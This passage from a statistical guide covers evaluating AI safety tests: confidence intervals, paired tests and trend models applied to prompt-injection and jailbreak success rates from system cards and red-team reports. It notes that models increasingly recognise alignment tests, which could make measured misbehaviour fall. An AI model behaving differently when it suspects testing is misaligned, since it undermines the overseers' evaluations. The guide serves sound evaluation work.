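For 0 of 100 this gives 2.95%, or about 3%. The table has higher limits because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side. Under the rule of three, which approximates the upper limit as 3/n, supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The prior matters when the data contain so little information. After 0 successes in 100, the one-sided Bayesian bound is 2.9% with the uniform prior and 1.9% with the Jeffreys prior. A developer who reports a Bayesian bound for a test with no successes should therefore state the prior.

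The Decoder reported a rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, which has an upper bound of 2.3%. VentureBeat puts the previous model, Opus 4.8, at about 31% in a test on 129 browser environments before safeguards engaged. Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large, but a difference in safeguards could explain part of it, so the two models need to be compared under the same safeguard settings.

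### Repeated tries on the same prompts

All these intervals assume independent attempts. Suppose instead that the 100 attempts are 20 prompts tried 5 times each. Some prompts are much more effective than others, so the five outcomes for one prompt tend to be the same. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this on a scale from 0 (attempts with the same prompt are no more alike than attempts with different prompts) to 1 (all attempts with a prompt have the same outcome). ρ equals the variance of the prompts' success probabilities divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their average. If those probabilities follow the beta distribution that SABER uses, ρ is 1 / (α + β + 1).

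The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. With *m* tries per prompt,

effective sample size = total attempts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 attempts have an effective sample size of about 33. At a rate of 10%, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points rather than the 3.0 that the binomial formula gives. More tries on the same prompts hardly help. Fifty tries per prompt would bring the total to 1,000 attempts but the effective sample size to only 39, and it could not exceed 40 however many tries were added. A hundred different prompts tried once each would have an effective sample size of 100, provided the prompts are independent.

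Data with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ. If the 20 prompts produced no successes in 100 tries, the cautious approach is to count each prompt as one observation, which raises the upper bound on the success rate from 3% to 14%.

The standard reference for this problem in AI evaluation is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, brought over the clustered standard error from the social sciences, where a cluster is a group of related observations such as pupils in one school. In the notation below, sᵢ is the score on attempt *i* and s̄ is the average score:

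clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different attempts within the same cluster. If attempts in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. When every prompt has the same number of attempts, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same standard error, which is the standard deviation of the prompts' success rates divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

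The correction can be large. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. At that ratio, DROP's 9,622 questions provide only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones.

The correction needs a fair number of clusters. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also produced intervals with the wrong coverage in small samples. The only method with the right coverage at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. A fitted model can also miss the clustering. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano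 Reyes, 2026) describes a simulation in which the fitted model estimated the variation between clusters as exactly zero, although the data contained some. An estimate of zero correlation from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the attempts were independent.

Testers can also use repeated tries to predict success over many tries, as SABER does. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extends the single beta curve to a mixture of up to four and adds confidence intervals to the predictions. Its predictions include the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. In a safety test, "success" could mean resisting an attack, so this would be the probability that a system withstands *k* attacks in a row.

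The tests covered 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task as the reference. When the mixture predicted results at 60 trials per task from five, its average error was 4.8 to 6.6 points on two sets of mathematics problems and 1.4 points on 3,600 science questions. Plugging in the observed rates gave errors of 12.9 to 14.8 points. With 30 tasks and five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The direct estimator was more accurate when the number of trials was at least *k*. All the data came from reasoning benchmarks, so it is still unknown how well the method works for attacks.

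### Two rounds with separate prompts

In the six-round example, the success rate fell from 12% in the first round to 5% in the last. The chi-squared test used all six rounds, but suppose a developer planned from the start to compare only these two. If the prompts in each round are separate random samples, the variances add:

standard error of the difference = √( p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂ )

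This gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Dividing the fall of 7 points by the standard error gives a *z* of about 1.8, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.07, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from −0.7 to 14.7 points. Newcombe's hybrid score method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, is more reliable at this sample size and gives an interval from −0.9 to 15.3 points.

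Fisher's exact test, a common alternative, gives a p-value of about 0.13 here. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it is too conservative in small samples, like the Clopper–Pearson interval. They prefer to draw many values from each round's beta posterior and count how often one exceeds the other. With uniform priors, the probability that the true rate was lower in the last round is about 96%. A developer could accurately describe the same data as "not significant" or as "96% likely to be an improvement". The 96% figure depends on the prior and includes falls of any size.

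All of these figures would be less reliable if a developer chose to compare the first and last of six rounds after seeing the results, because the developer could also have chosen the rounds with the highest and lowest rates.

### Two rounds with the same prompts

Using the same prompts in both rounds can make the comparison much more precise without extra testing. A prompt that is easy for one version of a system is usually easy for the next, and this shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by 2Cov(x₁, x₂)/n, where x₁ and x₂ are a prompt's success probabilities in the two rounds and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how strongly they vary together.

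With yes-or-no outcomes and one try per prompt, all the evidence about change is in the discordant pairs, the prompts whose outcome differed. Suppose the two rounds used the same 100 prompts, with these results:

| | Succeeded in last round | Failed in last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded in first round** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Failed in first round** | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

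Eight prompts stopped working and one started. If the system had not changed, each of these nine would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹, or 0.039. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The drop from 12% to 5% is significant in this test, although it was not in the unpaired test.

The totals alone don't determine the result. If only two prompts had succeeded in both rounds, the discordant pairs would have split 10 to 3, with a p-value of 0.09. If none had, the split would have been 12 to 5 and the p-value 0.14. Outsiders can therefore run the better test only if developers publish results per prompt, or at least the four counts in the table.

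*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software package that runs the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a chi-squared approximation otherwise. When each prompt has several tries, the package can use a permutation test on per-prompt rates. This test randomly flips the sign of each prompt's change and checks how often the average change is as large as the observed one.

The drawback of pairing is that the developer may have trained on the repeated prompts. If so, even a highly significant fall in the rate may not extend to other prompts.

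### How many attempts a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. For two independent rounds with equal numbers of attempts, the number needed per round is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 10% to 5%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 independent attempts per round. Detecting a halving becomes more expensive as systems get safer:

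| Fall in the true rate | Independent attempts per round |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Clustering attempts by prompt increases the sample needed. With five tries per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 430 attempts to about 1,300, on 260 prompts. Pairing the two measurements, by using the same prompts in both, reduces the sample needed. If 6% of prompts go from success to failure and 1% go the other way, about 210 shared prompts are enough to detect the fall from 10% to 5%.

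With 100 attempts per round, the power to detect that 5-point fall is only about 27%. Low power also means that every significant improvement will be exaggerated, because the standard error is about 3.7 points and an observed fall must exceed roughly 7.3 points to be significant.

Miller's more general formula splits the variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of each answer. More tries per question reduce only the second part. In one of his examples, a paired comparison of two models on 198 questions, going from one try per question to ten reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. He suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which would also avoid the small sample sizes where the normal approximation usually fails. Most red-team tests with human attackers are much smaller.

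### Many comparisons on one date

Developers usually test more than one indicator. If they test 20 independent indicators, each at the 5% level, and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm (or false success) is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, and it misses fewer real changes. With *m* tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. All the earlier p-values are significant.

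The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a looser target. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all reported findings. The analyst compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the last one that meets its threshold, and declares it and all smaller ones significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. The two procedures can disagree, as in this invented example with six indicators:

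| Indicator | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.210 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, four indicators have changed significantly. Holm's procedure keeps only A, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps A, B and C. Holm makes sense when a developer wants to announce improvements, since each false one would mislead the public. For an internal alarm, missing a real deterioration is usually worse than investigating a false one, so Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice. (Testing one indicator again and again over time creates a similar problem but needs different methods.)

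Comparisons between models multiply even faster, because six models form 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's two-model method with a single model for all the scores:

score = overall average + effect of the AI model + effect of the question + noise

An analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests in one step whether the AI models differ, and pairwise tests follow only if it detects a difference. With two models, the ANOVA is the same as Miller's paired test. In a simulation with four equally good models, six uncorrected pairwise tests found at least one false difference 19.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% after a Bonferroni correction and 5.2% for the ANOVA.

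Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Even with its 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs. He had to use unpaired tests because per-question results were not public. With paired tests, more of the gaps might have been significant.

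### No significant change is not the same as no change

A small test can easily miss a real change, as the six-round example showed, so treating a nonsignificant result as proof that safety has not changed would reward developers for testing less.

An equivalence test assumes that the rate changed by a meaningful amount unless there is enough evidence against it. The developer first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and then has to reject two hypotheses, each with a one-sided test at the 5% level: that the rate rose by at least the margin, and that it fell by at least the margin. In practice, the developer can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

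Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed in one round and 9 of 100 in the next. The 90% interval for the fall runs from about −5.8 to 7.8 points. The developer cannot claim either a significant change or equivalence within a margin of 3 points, and can only report that the test was too small. If the true rate is 10% in both rounds, demonstrating equivalence within 3 points with 80% power takes about 1,700 independent attempts per round.

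When only a deterioration matters, one of the two tests is enough, and it needs about 1,240 attempts. This is called a non-inferiority test, and it would suit the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models if the code gave a margin.

### Successive models in a system card

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 on several safety tests. Many of its tables bold the best score, with a note that the bolding doesn't account for the margin of error, so readers have to work out the uncertainty themselves.

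One test measures how often the models refuse malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Opus 5 refused 89.00% and Opus 4.8 refused 89.42%, which Anthropic describes as similar. The test has 61 prompts with 10 runs each. If all 610 runs were independent, the 90% interval for the change in the refusal rate would run from −3.3 to +2.5 points. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the runs give only as much information as 111 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −7.3 and +6.4 points. That interval is consistent with Opus 5 complying with malicious requests considerably more or less often than Opus 4.8. A paired analysis could narrow it, but the table gives only overall rates.

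In a test of malicious computer use with 112 tasks, the refusal rate rose from 81.70% to 93.75%. Both figures average results with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. Even if the two settings always agreed, so that there were only 112 independent observations per model, *z* would be 2.8 and the 95% interval for the increase would run from 3.6 to 20.5 points. This is good evidence of an improvement on tasks of this kind, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

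The card also reports prompt injection attacks on coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. With thinking enabled and no extra safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5. Both models faced the same scenarios, so McNemar's test is more appropriate than treating the counts as separate samples, which gives a *z* of 2.2. The p-value from McNemar's test could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.13, depending on how many scenarios had successful attacks against both models. It is below 0.05 if at least eight did. If the two models' results were unrelated, the overlap would be seven or eight on average, so it would probably reach eight if some scenarios were easier to attack on both models.

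But the significance test doesn't account for how the attacks were developed, which is a more serious problem with this comparison. The attacker optimised them against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then reused them on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in the earlier set, or resembled those models more closely than Opus 5 does, the attacks would fit it better, and Opus 5 would look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts to it.

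The Gray Swan results have the opposite problem. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, the single-attempt success rate fell from 0.5% against Opus 4.8 to 0.2% against Opus 5. If each attack ran once against each model, these rates correspond to 6 and 2 successes. A paired test on these counts cannot give a significant result, however the successes overlap. The smallest possible p-value is 0.125, which occurs when both attacks that beat Opus 5 also beat Opus 4.8, leaving four discordant pairs. Repeated runs of each attack would add some information, but detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.2% with 80% power takes about 6,100 independent attacks per model.

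## Estimating a trend over many test rounds

A developer with six or twelve test rounds can use all of them rather than just two, but first has to decide what kind of change to look for.

A straight line assumes that the rate moves in one direction at a constant speed. Analysts usually fit it to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = a + b × t

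On this scale, the line always predicts a rate between 0% and 100%. Each month multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^b.

Fitting a step means assuming that the rate is constant except for one jump on a known date, such as the date of a model release or policy change. This assumption is often realistic for AI, because a model's weights don't change between releases.

In a drifting-level model, the rate moves a little every month in no particular direction, so old rounds gradually become less relevant. This could describe a hosted product whose developer keeps adjusting the filters while attackers keep learning.

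The choice matters even with identical data. These are the results of fitting each model to the six invented rounds from earlier, with 12, 9, 14, 8, 7 and 5 successes in 100 attacks:

| Model | Estimated rate in round 6 | Forecast for round 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on the log-odds scale | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Step after round 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Level that drifts by about 1 point a month | 8.1% | 8.1% |

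The 95% interval for the true rate in round 12 is about 0.5% to 10% under the line model and 2.4% to 13.8% under the drifting-level model. Six rounds are too few to tell which forecast is right.

### Fitting a line to the six rounds

The best-fitting line has a slope *b* of −0.16 (standard error 0.085), so the odds of a successful attack fall by about 15% a month. The 95% interval for the monthly change runs from a 28% fall to practically no change.

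The Cochran–Armitage trend test checks for such a slope without fitting the whole model. It weights each round's successes by the round's distance from the middle of the series:

z = Σ (t − t̄) x(t) / √( p̂(1 − p̂) × n × Σ (t − t̄)² )

Here x(t) is the number of successes in round *t*, *n* is the number of attacks per round and p̂ is the pooled rate of 9.2%. The weights are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which makes the numerator −23.5 and the denominator 12.1. This gives a *z* of −1.95 and a p-value of about 0.05.

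The same data gave a p-value of 0.25 in the constant-rate test and 0.07 in the comparison of the first and last rounds. The constant-rate test covers any kind of variation between rounds, so it has five degrees of freedom. Its chi-squared of 6.6 consists of 3.8 for a straight-line trend and 2.8 for the scatter around that line. A value of 3.8 is borderline with one degree of freedom, but 6.6 is unremarkable with five. The first-to-last comparison has one degree of freedom, but it leaves out 400 of the 600 attacks. It gives an estimated fall of 7 points with a standard error of about 4, while a straight line fitted to the rates from all the rounds gives a fall of 6.7 points with a standard error of 3.5.

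If the true rate fell in a straight line from 12% to 6%, the constant-rate test would detect the decline 23% of the time, the first-to-last comparison 32% and the trend test 42%. Even the trend test would need about 255 attacks per round for 80% power. It gains power against steady trends by being less sensitive to other patterns, so it could easily miss a rate that rises for three rounds and then falls back. Assuming a straight line doesn't affect the false positive rate, which is about 5% when the true rate hasn't changed.

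Suppose the developer had released a new version after round 3. The natural test for a step compares 35 successes in 300 attacks before the release with 20 in 300 after it. This gives a *z* of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.03, the lowest so far. By choosing among four reasonable tests, a developer could report a p-value as high as 0.25 or as low as 0.03, and each is valid only if the developer would have used that test whatever the data showed. The problem is worse when nobody knows the date of the step. With six rounds, the step could fall in any of five places, and even if the rate never changed, the lowest of the five p-values would be at least as low as this one about one time in eight.

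Comparing how well a step and a line fit the data doesn't settle the choice between them either, since the six results are only about 1.4 times as probable under the best step after round 3 as under the best line. The developer should write down the test, the direction of change it will test for, and any release dates before the first round.

These tests assume fresh, independent prompts in each round. When all rounds use the same prompts, Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to more than two rounds. A logistic regression with a separate intercept for each prompt accounts for the repeated prompts when fitting a straight line.

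### A level that drifts

The drifting-level model is the simplest state-space model, in which a hidden true value changes over time and testers observe it with error. Statisticians call it the local-level model. It has two equations:

y(t) = θ(t) + e(t), where e(t) has variance s²

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + w(t), where w(t) has variance q²

As before, *y* is the reported rate, θ is the true rate and *e* is sampling noise. The new term *w* is the true rate's random movement between rounds, and *q* is the typical size of that movement. Both *e* and *w* are normally distributed with mean zero and are independent from round to round.

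The Kalman filter estimates θ from the data so far. Engineers used it to track the Apollo spacecraft, according to *Kalman filter*, a tutorial for psychologists (Hamaker and Berkhout, 2025). The filter repeats three steps every round. Suppose the estimate after the previous round was *m*, with variance *V*.

1. **Predict.** The level has no preferred direction, so the prediction for the next round is still *m*. The true rate may have moved in the meantime, so the variance of the prediction grows to P = V + q².
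2. **Compare.** The prediction error is r = y − m. Its variance is P + s², because both the prediction and the new result are uncertain.
3. **Update.** The new estimate is m + K × r, where *K* is a weight between 0 and 1. The new variance is (1 − K) × P.

The update is a weighted average of the prediction and the new result, with weights 1 − K and K. Their errors are independent, so the variance of this average is (1 − K)² × P + K² × s². Setting the derivative with respect to *K* to zero gives the weight that makes the variance smallest:

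K = P / (P + s²)

*K* is larger when the prediction is more uncertain and smaller when the test is noisier. A large *K* moves the estimate most of the way to the new result.

Hamaker and Berkhout note that the analyst also has to choose the filter's initial estimate and its variance, because there are no earlier data. A simple option is to start from the first round, with m = 12 and V = 2.9² = 8.41, using the sampling noise of 2.9 points calculated earlier. If the true rate drifts by 1 point a month, the prediction for round 2 is 12% with variance 9.41. The observed result is 9%, so the prediction error is −3. The weight is 9.41 / (9.41 + 8.41) = 0.53, and the new estimate is 12 − 0.53 × 3 = 10.4%. Over all six rounds, the estimates are 12.0%, 10.4%, 11.8%, 10.5%, 9.4% and 8.1%.

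The weight falls at first, because the filter knows little at the start, then settles at a constant value. In this steady state,

P = ( q² + q√(q² + 4s²) ) / 2

With s = 2.9, the newest round gets a weight of about 0.29 if the true rate drifts by 1 point a month and about 0.63 if it drifts by 3. When the newest round's weight is 0.29, the round before it gets 0.21, the one before that gets 0.15, and so on.

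Hamaker and Berkhout explain that the filter handles a missing round simply by making its prediction and skipping the update, and that analysts can treat unevenly spaced rounds as a regular series with gaps. After one skipped month, the weight on the next round rises from its steady-state value of 0.29 to 0.35. But the parameter estimates are trustworthy only if the rounds are missing at random, so a developer who doesn't publish the bad rounds will get a misleading estimate.

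### How fast the rate drifts

The filter needs a value for *q*, which in practice is unknown. The standard solution is maximum likelihood, which Hamaker and Berkhout describe. The analyst runs the filter with many candidate values and keeps the one that makes the observed prediction errors most probable.

A drift of about 1.8 points a month fits the six rounds best. But the results are only 1.7 times as probable with that drift as with none, and only 1.08 times as probable with a drift of 1 point as with a drift of 3. A likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level would not reject any drift between zero and about 7 points a month. The range is this wide because most of the movement between rounds is sampling noise. The typical difference between neighbouring rounds would be 4.1 points with no drift, 4.2 points with a drift of 1 and 5.1 points with a drift of 3, and five differences are far too few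 to tell these apart.

The answer therefore has to come from outside the series. A Bayesian analyst can put a prior on the drift, perhaps based on how much similar systems have changed between rounds. Another option is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for several plausible values:

| Assumed drift per month | Weight on round 6 | Estimate for round 6 (95% interval) | Estimated fall since round 1 | Probability that the true rate fell |
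|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 9.2% (6.8% to 11.5%) | 0 by assumption | 0 by assumption |
| 1 point | 0.30 | 8.1% (5.0% to 11.2%) | 1.9 points | 85% |
| 3 points | 0.63 | 6.1% (1.6% to 10.6%) | 5.1 points | 94% |

An analyst who thinks AI systems rarely change much from month to month will conclude that the rate fell by about 2 points, while one who expects large changes will conclude that it fell by 5. The attacks alone aren't enough to tell which analyst is right. If a report gives only one row of this table, readers can't see the assumption that matters most.

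Drift can also make the trend test significant. If the true rate drifts by 1 point a month in no particular direction, the Cochran–Armitage test will be significant about 10% of the time over six rounds. With a drift of 3 points, it will be significant about 38% of the time. The rate did move in these cases, so the results are not exactly false positives. But extending the trend line into the future would be a mistake, because next month's movement is equally likely to go either way.

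### Smoothing, low rates and residuals

The filter estimates each round from that round and the earlier ones. Smoothing also uses the later rounds, by running backwards through the series after the filter has finished. With a drift of 1 point, filtering lowers the reported rate of 14% in round 3 to 11.8%. Smoothing lowers it further, to 9.7%, because the next three results were lower, which suggests that the 14% was mostly noise. Filtering is the right choice for deciding what to do today. A retrospective report should use smoothing, but should not criticise a developer for reacting to a number that looked worse at the time.

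The normal distribution works poorly when rates are close to zero. Suppose a seventh round has no successes. With a drift of 3 points, the filter's estimate is 2.3% with a 95% interval from −2.2% to 6.8%, even though a success rate can't be negative. Recalculating the sampling noise from each round's own result is even worse. The standard error for 0 out of 100 is zero, so *K* equals 1, and the filter estimates the true rate as zero with no uncertainty.

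A binomial observation model avoids both problems. The number of successes in each round follows a binomial distribution, and the drift applies to the log-odds of the true rate instead of the rate itself. A drift of 0.12 in the log-odds changes the rate by about 1 percentage point when the rate is 9%, but only about 0.12 points when it is 1%. The simple update formulas no longer apply, so analysts fit these models by simulation or numerical approximation.

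The analyst can also use a shortcut in a spreadsheet, keeping running totals of successes and attacks and multiplying both by a fixed factor, such as 0.7, before adding each round's results. With a factor of 0.7, the newest round ends up with a weight of 0.3. After the six rounds and the seventh with no successes, the totals are about 16 successes in 306 attacks, which gives an estimate of 5.2% and a beta interval from about 3% to 8%.

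Before trusting a fitted model, the analyst should check the residuals (here, the prediction errors divided by their standard deviations). If the model is right, they behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One very large residual suggests a step, and a run of residuals with the same sign suggests a steady trend or an assumed drift that is too small. With a drift of 1 point, the residuals for rounds 2 to 6 are −0.7, 1.0, −1.1, −1.0 and −1.3. None is large, but the last three are all negative, which hints at a decline that the model doesn't include. With only five residuals, the analyst can at most detect a badly wrong model.

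### Errors that last for several rounds

Both the trend test and the basic filter assume no serial correlation, meaning that the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next. This assumption fails if an unusually skilled red team works on three consecutive rounds, or if one version of a judge model stays in use for half the series. If the correlation between neighbouring rounds is 0.5 and fades as rounds get further apart, the standard error of the slope in the six-round example grows by 18%, and the p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

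Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise*, study this problem in robotics, where errors in camera-based position measurements tend to persist. In a simulated example with correlated noise, the standard filter followed the measurements too closely and its stated uncertainty seemed too small. A version that modelled the correlation did better, and taking the last five measurements into account worked almost as well as using the whole history. However, this version needs a model of the correlation. Kurtz and Lin estimate theirs from 100 recorded errors in a setting where the true position is known, and a developer with six success rates has no comparable data.

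An error that lasts long enough looks the same as a change in the true rate. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. GPT-5.3 Codex said it might be in an alignment test in 11.7% of samples, GPT-5.4 in 17.3% and GPT-5.5 in 22.1%. Growing test recognition like this could lower measured rates of bad behaviour with each release, and a Kalman filter would estimate a falling level with no unusual residuals.

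### Choosing the start date

In the six-round example, the trend test gives a p-value of 0.05 when the series starts in round 1, 0.09 in round 2, 0.025 in round 3 and 0.39 in round 4. Round 3 had the highest rate, so a developer who starts the series there can report a significant improvement, while a critic who starts it in round 4 can report no evidence of one.

The choice of starting point can also change the direction of a trend in real data. A table in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how often several models responded safely to severe biological misuse prompts: 90.0% for GPT-5.2, 96.1% for GPT-5.4, 95.8% for GPT-5.5 and 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety improved if the series starts with GPT-5.2 but got worse if it starts with GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes the latest result as a slight regression relative to GPT-5.5. The table gives no sample sizes, and if each model was tested on separate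 prompts, the fall from 95.8% to 94.3% would be statistically significant only with at least about 1,600 prompts per model.

"The rate of progress we have seen since April 2026 is striking", AISI wrote in December 2026 about the cyber attack skills of AI models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That may well be true, but how strong it is as evidence depends on whether AISI picked April because progress seemed to speed up then. AISI was commenting on a new test, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed. AISI said that the test was solved the first time it was used, so there are no earlier results to compare with.

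The safest start date is one chosen for a reason unrelated to the results, for example because it was the first round to use the current judge. If there is no such reason, the analyst can show the estimated trend for every possible start date.

Charts can create a similar effect by plotting only records. Many of the capability charts in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, include a line showing the best result so far, which can never go down. If ten models each had a true score of 50% and a standard error of 5 points, the line would rise to about 58% on average. Some of the increases in the report are much too large to be explained this way. For example, the success rate on software tasks that take a human expert an hour went from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

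### After an alarming round

Developers are most likely to act after a bad result, but the next result is usually better even if nobody does anything, because of regression to the mean. A round looks unusually bad partly because noise made its result worse, and the next round's noise will probably be closer to average.

Suppose the developer reacted to the 14% in round 3 by adding a filter, and then measured 8% in round 4. If the true rate was 9.2% all along and the filter had no effect, round 4 would have had a 93% chance of being below 14% and a 43% chance of being 8% or lower. To find out whether the filter works, the developer could run the same fresh attacks with and without it. An option that takes less work is to repeat round 3 before adding the filter and use the repeat as the baseline.

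The GPT-5.6 card may contain an example of regression to the mean. OpenAI ran a large automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, and measured the best one on a set of cyber security tasks. OpenAI reports that this jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after additional safeguards. If OpenAI picked it for its score on the same tasks, the 10.0% is probably a little too high. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole fall to zero, but the 0% is weak evidence about other attacks, because OpenAI used this jailbreak to guide the new safeguards.

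### The time it takes to find a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so its success rate is always 100% and can't show progress. It therefore also reports how much expert time each jailbreak takes. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, six months apart, the first system took 10 minutes to jailbreak, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

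These figures come from only two systems, which the report doesn't name. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so they can't be used to estimate the scatter around a trend. Even so, published descriptions soon made them sound like a trend. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents them as an increase "between model generations" and a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Computer Weekly wrote that the time had increased "across multiple model generations".

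A single search time is also a very noisy measurement. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, search times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Even if two systems were equally hard to break, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. This model probably overstates the noise here, because the experts hardly had to search in the first test. The two times are weaker evidence of a difference than the fact that a public attack broke one system but not the other.

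The larger problem is how much systems differ at any one time. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's work, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". He says that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours, a tenfold difference that doesn't reflect a trend over time. For a single model, breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The Institute says that progress can seem "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and categories it measures. The two tests therefore compare two systems. They are good evidence that the best defences against biological misuse became much stronger, but they don't give a rate of improvement for AI systems in general.

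Later results can't be added to this series. According to OpenAI, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The earlier figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours are for a different kind of misuse, so the three together don't show that progress has stalled. OpenAI also reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, but AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't do. Davies says that his team has responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so a constant attack time could even be a sign of stronger safeguards.

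A step model may fit these data better than a line. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in specific defences, and little to models becoming more capable. If so, safeguards would improve sharply when a company adds a layer of protection and stay the same otherwise, so the date of the next test would be a poor predictor of its result.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test that could produce a trend if repeated. The non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models under identical conditions. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their cost is only known to exceed $14,200. These results come from a single date. Running the same attacks again next year would show whether the models had become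 more resistant to them, though developers will have had a year to block these publicly documented techniques. A repeat would also need to treat $14,200 as a lower limit, because recording it as the actual cost could make a bigger search budget look like an improvement in safety.

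## Incident counts and their random variation

Incident counts need their own method for comparing two periods, starting from the Poisson model, because nobody chooses how many incidents occur the way testers choose how many attacks to run.

### Comparing two counts

The usual measure of change is the rate ratio, which divides the number of incidents per day in the second period by the number per day in the first. With *y* incidents in a period of *t* days,

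rate ratio = (y₂ / t₂) / (y₁ / t₁)

Ratios have a lopsided distribution, so analysts calculate the interval on the logarithmic scale. Under the Poisson model, the logarithm of a count has a variance of about 1/y, which gives

standard error of the log ratio = √(1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

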